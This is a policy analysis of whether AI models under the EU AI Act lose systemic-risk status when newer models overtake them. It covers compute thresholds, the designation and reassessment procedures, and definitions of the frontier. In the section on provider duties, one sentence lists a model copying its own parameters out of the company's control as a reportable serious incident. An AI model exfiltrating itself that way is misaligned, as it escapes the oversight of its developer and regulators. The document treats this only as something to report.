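# Should an AI model lose systemic-risk status when newer models overtake it?

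## What systemic-risk status means for an AI model

Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, AI models with systemic-risk status carry the heaviest safety duties. A model usually gains the status by comparison with the most advanced models of its day, and those change quickly. OpenAI released the language model GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025. It scores 149.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. That was less than a point behind the two highest-scoring models of the time, both also from OpenAI. Five days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1. By June 2026 the top score was 162.5, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and GPT-5.1 was nearly 13 points behind. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Developers can still buy access to GPT-5.1,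 and OpenAI does not plan to shut it down until 1 April 2027.

Newer models usually overtake a leading model within months. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the same index for roughly a year after March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, no model since has led for even a third as long. Using Epoch's data, the news site The Decoder reported 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, so a typical leading model will spend most of its commercial life behind newer ones.

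### The models the law covers

Only general-purpose AI models can have systemic-risk status. Article 3 of the Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

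The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this part of the Act. As a rule of thumb, the Commission presumes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model can meet these criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computation went into training it.

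A floating-point operation is a single calculation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these calculations used to make a model. The count includes the main training run, later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model) and the generation of artificial training data. Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. They may estimate the total by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

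The frontier is the set of the most capable models that exist at a given date. Epoch's index ranks models that people outside the developing company can test, so it measures the frontier of released models, and companies may have stronger unreleased ones. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which suggests that unreleased models do not set the legal standard either.

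### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a danger that is specific to the capabilities of the strongest models, matters for the EU market as a whole, and can spread widely as other companies build on the model. A risk can matter on that scale because of the model's very large reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

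The strongest models are those with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition does not list dangerous abilities or set a fixed level of skill. The Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. A model's position relative to the definition can therefore change even if the model itself does not.

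Lawmakers took the term "systemic risk" from finance. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that in finance it means the danger that one failure will bring down others across a connected system, whereas the AI Act also covers harm that arises from a model's interaction with society. Bank regulators keep a list of "systemic" institutions that face stricter rules, and people disagree there too about how a firm gets off the list.

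### Two ways into the status

A model can gain the status automatically, by classification, or through an individual decision of the Commission, known as designation.

A model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for counting as general-purpose. In Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lawmakers described compute as one of several approximations for capability. They expected the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improved, and to supplement it with tests of what models can do. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the July 2026 text.

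Compute has a large practical advantage because a provider can estimate it before training starts. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive during training. The provider may argue at that point that its model is an exception.

Compute is a rough measure of capability, though. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for GPT-5.1. It estimates that GPT-5, the predecessor, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold, but marks the figure as speculative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026 whose trained parameters anyone can download, scores about the same as GPT-5.1 on the index. Epoch estimates its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If these estimates are right, the presumption treats models of nearly equal ability differently.

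Designation allows the Commission to reach models that the compute threshold misses. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The criteria stand in Annex XIII, which in its original version lists:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
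- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how readily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- its impact on the EU market through reach, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access
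- the number of registered end users

Most of these criteria concern the model itself, but the last two concern its users. This difference matters for an overtaken model, which can keep its users, or gain more if its price falls. It is less clear how far the Commission could rely on reach alone to designate a model, because Recital 111 treats reach as a separate ground from high capability, while Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

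The Commission can also designate a model that met the conditions for classification if its provider failed to notify the Commission. The duties then apply from when the model met the conditions, rather than from when the provider learns of the decision, as in an ordinary designation.

### What the status requires of a provider

Article 55 adds four duties to those that apply to every general-purpose model. The provider must:

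- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing AI, together with possible corrective measures
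- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Commission also counts serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control. It expects providers to assess and mitigate risk continuously for as long as the model exists, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before key decisions. It can fine providers for violations up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model from the market.

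Losing the status would end all four duties. If GPT-5.1 has the status and were to lose it, OpenAI could keep selling it in Europe, and Article 55 would no longer require the company to test it again, report serious incidents or protect its parameters from theft. OpenAI might still do some of this work, because some of it serves the company's own interests and other laws may require part of it.

If a model lost systemic-risk status, its provider would still have duties, though mostly paperwork. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers outside the EU also need a representative inside it. The Commission supervises these duties too,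 so it would still have oversight of an overtaken model.

Providers of open-source models would gain more from losing the status. The Act exempts them from the two documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative if the licence is free and open-source, the parameters are public and the provider does not charge for the model. Models with systemic-risk status cannot use this exemption, as the Commission notes in its answers to common questions. If such a model lost the status, its provider would have few duties beyond the copyright policy and the training summary.

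### Versions and dates

To tell whether a newer model has overtaken an older one, we need to know where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, which builds general abilities from a very large body of data. It counts everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, as part of the same model.

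Product names therefore don't determine whether two releases count as separate models. OpenAI sells GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 separately and will retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.1 in April 2027. If both descend from one pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as a single model, and any systemic-risk status it had would continue after GPT-5 was retired. An update could also move an older model back towards the frontier.

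A different rule applies when a company modifies someone else's model. The company generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original had systemic-risk status, the modified model has it too. All of this is the Commission's interpretation of the Act. It doesn't bind providers or the Court of Justice of the European Union, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

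The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to designate models since the same day. It has been able to enforce the duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed several of its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, still lists both dates for models in its timeline.

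The Commission's 2025 guidelines give providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. Some of these models will be shut down before then. GPT-4o had the top score on Epoch's index when OpenAI released it in May 2024, and the company plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027. Copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, stay in use whatever its developer decides.

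### The question and the main answers

People who judge a model by its rank would remove systemic-risk status from one in GPT-5.1's position, on the grounds that the status exists for the most advanced models and newer ones have passed it. People who judge it by absolute capability, meaning what it can do or help a person do regardless of other models, would keep the status for as long as those abilities remain dangerous. People who judge it by marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with other available models and tools, would end the status once the same capabilities are widely available, whether or not the model has been overtaken. Other proposals leave the choice of test partly open and focus on procedure. The status could expire on a set date unless the regulator renews it, it could continue subject to regular review, or an older model could keep it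 with lighter duties.

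## How a model can lose the status under European law

The AI Act has no rule that removes a model's systemic-risk status because a newer model has overtaken it. Three procedures can remove the status. A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission of the model, the provider of a designated model can later ask for a reassessment, and the Commission can raise the compute threshold for all models.

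| Procedure | Who starts it | When | Who makes the case | When the duties end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting classification, Article 52(2) | Provider | With the notification | Provider | When the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the arguments |
| Reassessment, Article 52(5) | Provider of a designated model | At the earliest six months after designation | Provider, with new reasons | Not specified |
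| Higher threshold, Article 51(3) | Commission | When necessary to reflect the state of the art | Commission | Depends on the amending act |

None of these ways of losing the status fits GPT-5.1 very well. If the model has the status because of its training compute, OpenAI's chance to contest it presumably came in 2025, when the model was at or near the frontier.

### Contesting classification

When a provider notifies the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, it may also argue that the model should not have systemic-risk status. The test in Article 52(2) is narrow. The provider must demonstrate that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of "its specific characteristics", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which marks no changes from the 2026 amendments.

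The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider to make two arguments. The provider can try to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, so the compute figure is misleading in its case. Or it can accept that the model has those capabilities but argue that the model presents no systemic risk for some other reason.

The notification can fall due before training is complete, so a provider may have to make its case before the model is finished. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore allow forecasts, including benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller training runs, alongside any results the provider already has. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, input and output types, the tools it will use, and its context length (how much text it can take in at once).

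The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission considers whether the provider's arguments are substantiated well enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question, and how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. Other things being equal, the presumption should therefore be easier to rebut for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 10^26.

Much of the evidence will come from the provider's own tests. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' criteria, and that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that are hard to compare across companies. This is a particular problem here because the Commission must compare one company's model with models that other companies tested differently.

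Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission gives reasons for its decision either way. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider has to carry out the Article 55 duties while it waits.

If the European Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model keeps its status, and the duties apply from the moment it met the condition for classification. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end once it has informed the provider. But the provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information it gave turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. It may also designate the same model later under the Annex XIII criteria, for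 example after a large rise in the number of users.

### Why safeguards are not a ground for exclusion

Suppose a company concedes that its model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, but says that its filters block such requests. The European Commission does not accept this as a reason to exclude the model from systemic-risk status, whether the filters are in place or only planned. In its view, the model still poses systemic risks, and the company must keep assessing and mitigating them. The filters can count towards the company's duty to mitigate risk under Article 55.

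There is also a practical reason, which the Commission does not spell out. If filters could end the status, they would also end the provider's duties under Article 55 to test the filters and to protect the model from thieves, who could run it without them. The provider would have to notify the Commission again before removing the filters, but it would not have those duties until then.

The provider of an overtaken model therefore has to rely on the model's limited capabilities or some other characteristic of the model, and not on a good safety record that results from the provider's own monitoring.

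The position is less clear when people other than the provider have reduced the risk. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, says that the models in the class may change over time as the state of the art advances and as society adapts to more capable models. If banks and software companies have learned to defend themselves against everything a 2024 model can do, the risk is lower even though the provider has not mitigated anything. The Commission appears willing to consider this when it redraws the class as a whole, but it has not said whether a single provider could use it as an argument.

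### Reassessment of a designated model

Under Article 52(5), the provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider can ask again after another six months.

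A provider can request a reassessment, but the Commission only has to take the request into account and "may decide" whether to carry one out. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. It also does not specify when the duties end if the provider succeeds. They would probably end when the Commission informs the provider, as with an accepted rebuttal, but this is an inference.

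Being overtaken should normally count as a new reason. Models released after the designation are new developments, and their benchmark scores are reasonably objective evidence. A provider would have more difficulty if its model was already behind when the Commission designated it, as could happen with a model designated for its many business users.

It is harder to show that the change matters. On reassessment, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether it can still consider the model to present systemic risks. Several of these criteria stay the same however many newer models appear, including the model's number of parameters, amount of training data, training compute and level of autonomy. Its benchmark ranking and number of users can change. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so the Commission can weigh a fall in rank against those that have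 not changed. Providers cannot know in advance how much weight it will give to rank.

Some designated models appear to fall outside the reassessment procedure. Article 52(5) covers designations under Article 52(4), but when a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission designates it under Article 52(1). Read literally, the Act gives that provider no right to request reassessment. Lawmakers may have intended this as a penalty for concealing a model, or they may have overlooked the gap.

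No provision expressly describes how the Commission could lift a designation on its own initiative. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep a list of models with systemic-risk status up to date. This suggests that it should remove models that no longer belong there, but the article contains no procedure for doing so.

### Raising the compute threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, binding legislation it makes under a power granted by lawmakers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. Providers have no right to apply for a change to the threshold.

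The European Commission accepts in its FAQ that it has a duty to adjust the threshold. But it also judges when an adjustment is necessary, so a provider would struggle to compel one.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Better algorithms allow developers to reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Raising it could make sense if regulators learn that models above the threshold pose little risk, if society becomes better at managing the risk, or if cheaper computing brings many small developers within the rules. The paper also criticises Article 51(3) for mentioning hardware efficiency, which affects who can afford to train a large model but not what the model can do, and for omitting better knowledge of which models are dangerous.

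Only an increase in the threshold could release existing models, and it would not release them automatically. The threshold creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, but the status depends on the capabilities themselves. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the law would no longer presume that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP had these capabilities. The model would still meet the condition in Article 51(1) if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models. The main effect would be to shift the burden of proof to the Commission, which would have to show that the model belonged in the class. Article 51(3) has no transitional rule for models already on the market, so the delegated act would need to settle their position.

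Compute is a poor way to identify overtaken models, because a company may have used more compute on an old model than a competitor later used on a better one. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would remove the presumption from both a mediocre 2024 model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a much stronger 2026 model trained with the same amount.

Heim and Koessler describe an alternative in which the threshold moves automatically, for example by always being a tenth of the training compute of the largest model. Older models would then fall below it without anyone having to decide. EU lawmakers instead chose a fixed threshold and tasked a regulator with updating it, so they do not seem to have wanted the class to change automatically.

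The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and other indicators, which could track a model's rank more closely than compute does. From September 2024 to June 2025, its in-house research service, the JRC (2025), coordinated a pool of experts who developed methods for determining when a model might pose systemic risks, and the Commission can draw on this work.

### Whether the status follows rank

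How much these procedures matter depends on what Article 3(64) means by "the most advanced" models. If the phrase means the most advanced models today, a model may stop meeting the definition as others improve. If it means the most advanced when the provider notified the Commission, later releases don't affect whether the model meets the definition.

Heim and Koessler argue that lawmakers meant the definition to track the frontier as it moves. If lawmakers had meant the frontier on a particular date, such as the day the Act entered into force, they would have named that date to provide legal certainty. On this reading, the compute threshold must also move with the frontier.

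In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve, and does not read the definition as setting a fixed level. Its earlier questions and answers described the class as the most advanced models "at that point in time", along with others that have an equivalent impact.

A rising standard does not necessarily remove models already in the class. A university can make its entrance exam harder every year without expelling the students who passed an easier one. A model could lose the status only if the law required it to be tested again.

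Some of the wording supports repeated testing. Article 51(1) applies to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense. The Commission's remark about society's adaptation also suggests that models can leave the class. A rising frontier could change the class just by adding new models, but adaptation to advanced AI could hardly add any, so it makes sense as a reason for change only if some models leave.

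One passage in the guidelines suggests that a model would not lose the status when newer models overtake it. When a provider contests classification, the European Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", which seems to mean a single test on that date. However, the passage describes a procedure that takes place at notification, so the Commission may not have had later changes in mind.

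The duties also run for the model's whole lifecycle. If a model lost the status as soon as a competitor passed it, most leading models would have these duties for only a few weeks after release, and it would make little sense for the law to emphasize the lifecycle. This argument is weaker if "the most advanced" covers a broad group near the top, because a model might then keep the status for a year or two. Supporters of the moving standard can also reply that the lifecycle duties apply only to models that have the status, so they are not evidence of how long the status lasts.

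Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which raises a similar difficulty. By then, every such model will be at least two years old, and almost all will be far behind the frontier. If overtaken models lost the status automatically, hardly any of these providers would ever have to comply with Article 55 for those models. The deadline would still matter for the copyright and documentation duties, but lawmakers did not limit it to those.

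The European Commission can also take a model's reach into account when it designates a model. It has said that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or scaffolding, meaning software that gives a model tools and lets it work through longer tasks. An overtaken model with many users could therefore keep its systemic-risk status, but this would take a decision by the Commission, because popularity alone does not extend a classification based on compute.

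Taken together, the texts establish that the standard for gaining the status rises with the frontier. They give much weaker support to the idea that a model loses the status automatically, without anyone deciding it. Automatic loss would also make a provider's legal duties depend on competitors' release dates and contestable benchmark comparisons. Heim and Koessler's argument from legal certainty supports a moving standard for entry but counts against automatic loss.

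### The gap for models classified by compute

Suppose a company notified the Commission of a model in late 2025 and raised no objection, because the model was plainly among the best. If the model is well behind by late 2027, the company cannot use Article 52(2), which requires it to present its arguments with the notification. It also cannot use Article 52(5), because the Commission never designated the model.

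The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists the documents that companies should submit, including notifications and requests for reassessment under Article 52(5). It likewise lists no application for a model that was classified as posing systemic risk because of its training compute and has since been overtaken by newer models. A search in December 2026 found no legal commentary on this gap, so the interpretations below are inferred from the Act and the Commission's guidance.

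On a strict reading, the company cannot request a reassessment and must wait for the Commission to raise the threshold. This reading fits the wording best, because lawmakers wrote a reassessment procedure and limited it to designated models. They may have expected regular increases in the threshold to release the other models. The outcome is still odd, because a company whose model the Commission designated after an individual assessment can ask for release every six months, while a company whose model crossed a rough numerical threshold cannot ask at all, even though both have the same duties.

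The company might argue that it needs no procedure, because a model that no longer matches the most advanced ones no longer has the high-impact capabilities that Article 51(1) requires. But Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities based on the amount of compute used to train it. That amount never falls, so the presumption continues to apply. If the company stopped its safety work based on its own analysis, it would probably have to prove its case during enforcement proceedings, and could be fined if it failed.

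A more generous reading would open reassessment to every model with systemic-risk status. Recital 111, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* page reproduces alongside the articles, refers to a provider whose model "has been designated" and does not mention Article 52(4). This could help a company whose model the Commission designated for failure to notify, but it offers less to one whose model was never designated. A recital can also only guide the interpretation of an article, not override its wording.

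Heim and Koessler, writing a year before the guidelines, assumed Article 52(2) was more flexible. They expected that a provider could stop further assessments and drop its precautionary security measures if evaluations showed that a model above the threshold posed no systemic risk. Thorough evaluations usually come after training, but the notification may be due before it begins, so their account works only if a provider can return to the Commission with new evidence.

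A provider may be able to notify the Commission a second time, since Article 52 does not forbid it. The Commission requires a second notification when facts change after it has accepted a provider's arguments, but that requirement serves to bring models back into the systemic-risk class. Neither the Act nor the guidelines contain an equivalent for facts that change in the provider's favour, and the Commission could refuse to consider a late submission.

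The company could also raise the matter informally with the AI Office. The European Commission says that safety measures should be proportionate to the systemic risks, so the Office might accept less testing for an old and well-understood model. That would lower the company's compliance costs, but the model would keep its systemic-risk status.

### Two models worked through the rules

If a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the company released that model in Europe in June 2024, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply, because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the Act applies to such models from 2 August 2027.

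Notification is one of the obligations, so the company can arguably wait until the summer of 2027 to notify the Commission. Waiting would help the company considerably, because the Commission judges rank at the time of notification, and by then the model will be three years old. The company could submit benchmark results showing how far behind the model is. The Commission would consider actual performance as well as training compute, which counts against the company. If the Commission accepted the arguments, the Article 55 duties would end when it informed the company. The Commission could still designate the model if, for example, many European businesses were using it.

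If the company notified the Commission in 2025 without raising any objection, it may have given up this opportunity.

If a model with the same training compute is released in October 2025 instead, the transitional period does not apply, and the company has to notify the Commission in 2025, when the model may still be close to the frontier. The company would probably lose any argument about rank at that point. When newer models later overtake its model, it faces the gap described above. In late 2027, two models with equal training compute, and perhaps equal ability, could therefore be treated differently, with the duties applying only to the one released later, which lawmakers probably did not intend.

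The second example is a smaller model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This is below the threshold, so its provider does not have to notify the Commission on grounds of compute. Suppose the Commission designates the model on 1 September 2026 because it performs very well, works autonomously for long periods and has 15,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. The duties that come with designation begin when the Commission informs the provider.

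The provider can request reassessment from 1 March 2027. If several better models have appeared by then, their release is a new and objective fact that the provider can document in detail. If the Commission designated the model mainly because its capabilities were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, the provider has a good case, because the standard for comparison has risen.

The provider has a weaker case if the designation rested on autonomy or reach. The model can still do everything it could do in September, and if the provider has cut its price, the number of business users may have grown to 25,000. The Commission could decline to reassess the model. If it reassessed the model and confirmed the designation on 1 June, the provider could submit another request from 1 December 2027. A higher compute threshold would not help in the meantime, because the model was never above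 the old one.

### What the Commission has done so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic-risk status is published, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A search in December 2026 found no official list and no announcement that the Commission had designated a model, accepted a provider's arguments or removed a model's status. The Commission may have made such decisions without announcing them. Without a list, outsiders cannot be sure which models have the status or have lost it.

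The European Commission reports on its enforcement powers page that the AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and mitigate risk. The Commission calls these dialogues its first tool of choice and plans to continue or intensify them now that it can also impose fines. Questions about an ageing model would probably come up first in these dialogues, out of public view.

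The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, although the leading models have improved greatly since lawmakers chose it. More detailed rules on designation do not appear to be close. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published in February by the regulatory news service MLex, describes an internal Commission document that set priorities for the year. The Commission had included procedural rules for general-purpose models among its priorities but given low priority to rules on the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. Reassessment uses the same criteria, so providers that want to know how a model could lose the status will probably have to wait.

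Enforcement is at an early stage. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the first test of the rules to October. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says it is hard to predict how the AI Office will use its powers, and advises companies to determine which of their models the rules now cover and document their reasoning.

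## The case for judging a model by its rank

People who would release an overtaken model from its extra duties usually argue that the most capable models are most likely to have dangers no one has seen before, and that regulators have few people to look for them. They conclude that the duties should move on to newer models as older ones become familiar. This is an argument about good policy, so it does not depend on what Article 3(64) means by "the most advanced" models.

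### New dangers appear first at the frontier

Heim and Koessler argue that models trained with more compute than any before them are the most important to cover, because they may have dangerous abilities that are hard to predict. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published before GPT-5's release, makes a similar prediction from the history of language models. The leading models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and the big companies were investing on the assumption that this would continue. A regulator that tests the largest new models should therefore find out early if a model becomes able to help someone design a bioweapon.

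Compute is only loosely linked to danger, though. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms may let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than expected. A rule that covers only the largest models can miss small dangerous ones and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. This is a stronger objection to using compute to identify the frontier than to focusing on frontier models.

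Older models can also gain abilities after release. Heim and Koessler cite research in which better fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques improved models as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, gains of that size equal one to two years of progress. They expect such techniques to leave the order of models mostly unchanged, because some work better on larger models. Even so, an older model may now be able to do something it could not do when its provider tested it.

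The claim also concerns only where a danger appears first. A model with a dangerous ability keeps it after a stronger competitor is released.

### Experience with a model reduces uncertainty

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the safety claims of leading AI companies. It limits the proposal to frontier systems partly because people understand new systems least. Heim and Koessler rely on the same idea when they argue for raising a compute threshold once large models prove harmless. Two years of use by millions of people provides evidence that tests before release cannot.

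Two years of use can reduce uncertainty about a model without reducing its risk. It might show that the model is harmless, or that it is very good at helping criminals break into computers, and the second finding would be a reason to keep the duties. Experience therefore justifies lifting the duties only if someone checks what it showed, and a rule based purely on rank does not require anyone to check.

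Incident reports under Article 55 are one of the main ways a regulator would learn how a model behaves in use. If the reporting duty ends when a competitor overtakes the model, the regulator may stop receiving this evidence. The evidence it already has will also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust the software around a model and people start using it differently.

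Brundage and colleagues point out that what auditors learn from the most advanced systems can improve the tests and safeguards for weaker ones. A test that researchers develop in 2026 for a new kind of cyberattack may well work on a model from 2024. But someone still has to run it on the older model, and a provider without Article 55 duties may see no reason to.

### Regulators have few staff

If models enter the systemic-risk class every month and never leave, the class will keep growing. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI developer Cohere, warns that regulators could become overwhelmed if too many models require close scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes that test frontier AI for safety have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical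 staff, and its US counterpart has substantially fewer resources.

The shortage is real, but the regulator's workload depends only loosely on the number of models in the class. Under the AI Act, providers do the testing, risk mitigation and security work, and the AI Office supervises them. The Office can concentrate on the newest models and still keep its power to act on an older one if something goes wrong. If it already spends little time on an older model, removing that model's status barely reduces its workload.

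Removing the status from overtaken models would save providers more work than it would save the regulator. Providers are also short of safety staff, and a company with ten ageing models has to keep all ten under review. Each model should need less work over time, because the tests and protections already exist, but it still needs some. The work saved for providers seems a better argument for removing the status than the regulator's staffing, although it applies equally to an old model that is still dangerous.

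### From attention to legal status

These three claims support the view that regulators should scrutinize frontier models most closely. They do not by themselves show that the law should free all older models from systemic-risk obligations, because regulators can concentrate on the frontier while those obligations still apply to the models behind it.

Supporters of judging a model by its rank can reasonably reply that a duty the regulator has no time to supervise mainly burdens careful companies, because careless ones will ignore it. They could add that a short list of models with real supervision would protect the public better than a long list without it. How far this is true depends on whether the regulator would use the saved time to supervise newer models.

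*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. If the purpose is to discourage misuse of particular dangerous abilities, it suggests classifying models by their performance on tests of those abilities. If the purpose is to prevent large-scale disruption, it suggests a measure of impact, such as the number of users. By the same logic, rank fits a rule meant to discover new abilities, because whether an ability is new depends on what earlier models could do. The systemic-risk rules serve all three purposes, so rank can be only part of the test.

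### Ways to define "behind"

A rule based on rank needs a measure of distance from the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum wrote this deliberately broad definition to decide which companies can join, not to assign legal duties.

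Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if its performance is "no more than a year behind" the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. This is almost the same as the Forum's rule, since both require a model to keep up with the best that was available a year ago. They see the main difference as being that their definition covers whole systems, meaning a model together with the software around it. For an ageing model, it matters more that the Forum also accepts high-risk assessments, because a model with mediocre general scores could still qualify by leading on one of those.

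Training compute is a simpler measure. A rule could cover every model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, like the moving threshold that Heim and Koessler describe. This rule would be easy to apply, but knowing compute early is no longer an advantage when deciding whether a model should lose its systemic-risk status. Bommasani and colleagues note that test results arrive only after development and evidence of impact only after release. Both are available by the time a model is old, so there is less reason to rely on compute as a stand-in for capability.

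A regulator could instead use a percentile, ranking models every year on an index that combines several signs of risk and covering the top 5% to 10%. This rule would always cover some models, however much training compute changed. The number covered would depend on how many models the regulator ranked, since 10% of 50 models is five and 10% of 500 is 50. If hundreds of developers released small models, more of the strong models would stay covered, even though they hadn't changed.

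Finally, a regulator could set a maximum gap on a capability index such as Epoch AI's. A gap of 14 points would be about one year of progress at the recent pace.

| Definition | What it measures | When a record-setting model leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One year behind | Benchmark performance | When a better model has been available for 12 months |
| One order of magnitude | Training compute | When another training run is more than ten times as large |
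| Top 5% to 10% | Several signs of risk | When enough models rank above it |
| 14-point gap | Score on Epoch AI's index | When the leading score is more than 14 points higher |

### When a record-setting model would drop out

Under the order-of-magnitude rule, a model stays in scope while

log₁₀ C ≥ log₁₀ F(t) − d

C is the model's training compute, F(t) is the compute used in the largest training run up to date t, and d is how many orders of magnitude C may fall below F(t). The logarithm counts powers of ten, so log₁₀ of 10^25 is 25. With d = 1, a model stays in scope until someone completes a training run more than ten times as large.

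If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, a model that sets a record drops out after d ÷ log₁₀ g years. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about fourfold a year, so with d = 1 the model would drop out after 1 ÷ 0.602 = 1.66 years, or 20 months. With fivefold growth, it would drop out after 17 months. Most models do not set records and would drop out sooner. A model trained with a third of the record amount of compute starts almost half the permitted distance behind the record, and would drop out after nine or ten months. The actual dates would be less regular because the largest run grows in jumps.

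The calculation for a capability index is even simpler, since it only divides the permitted gap by the yearly trend. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a record-setting model would fall out of a 14-point band after 12 months. Epoch AI's past scores show how this rule and the one-year rule would have worked for three models that led the index at release.

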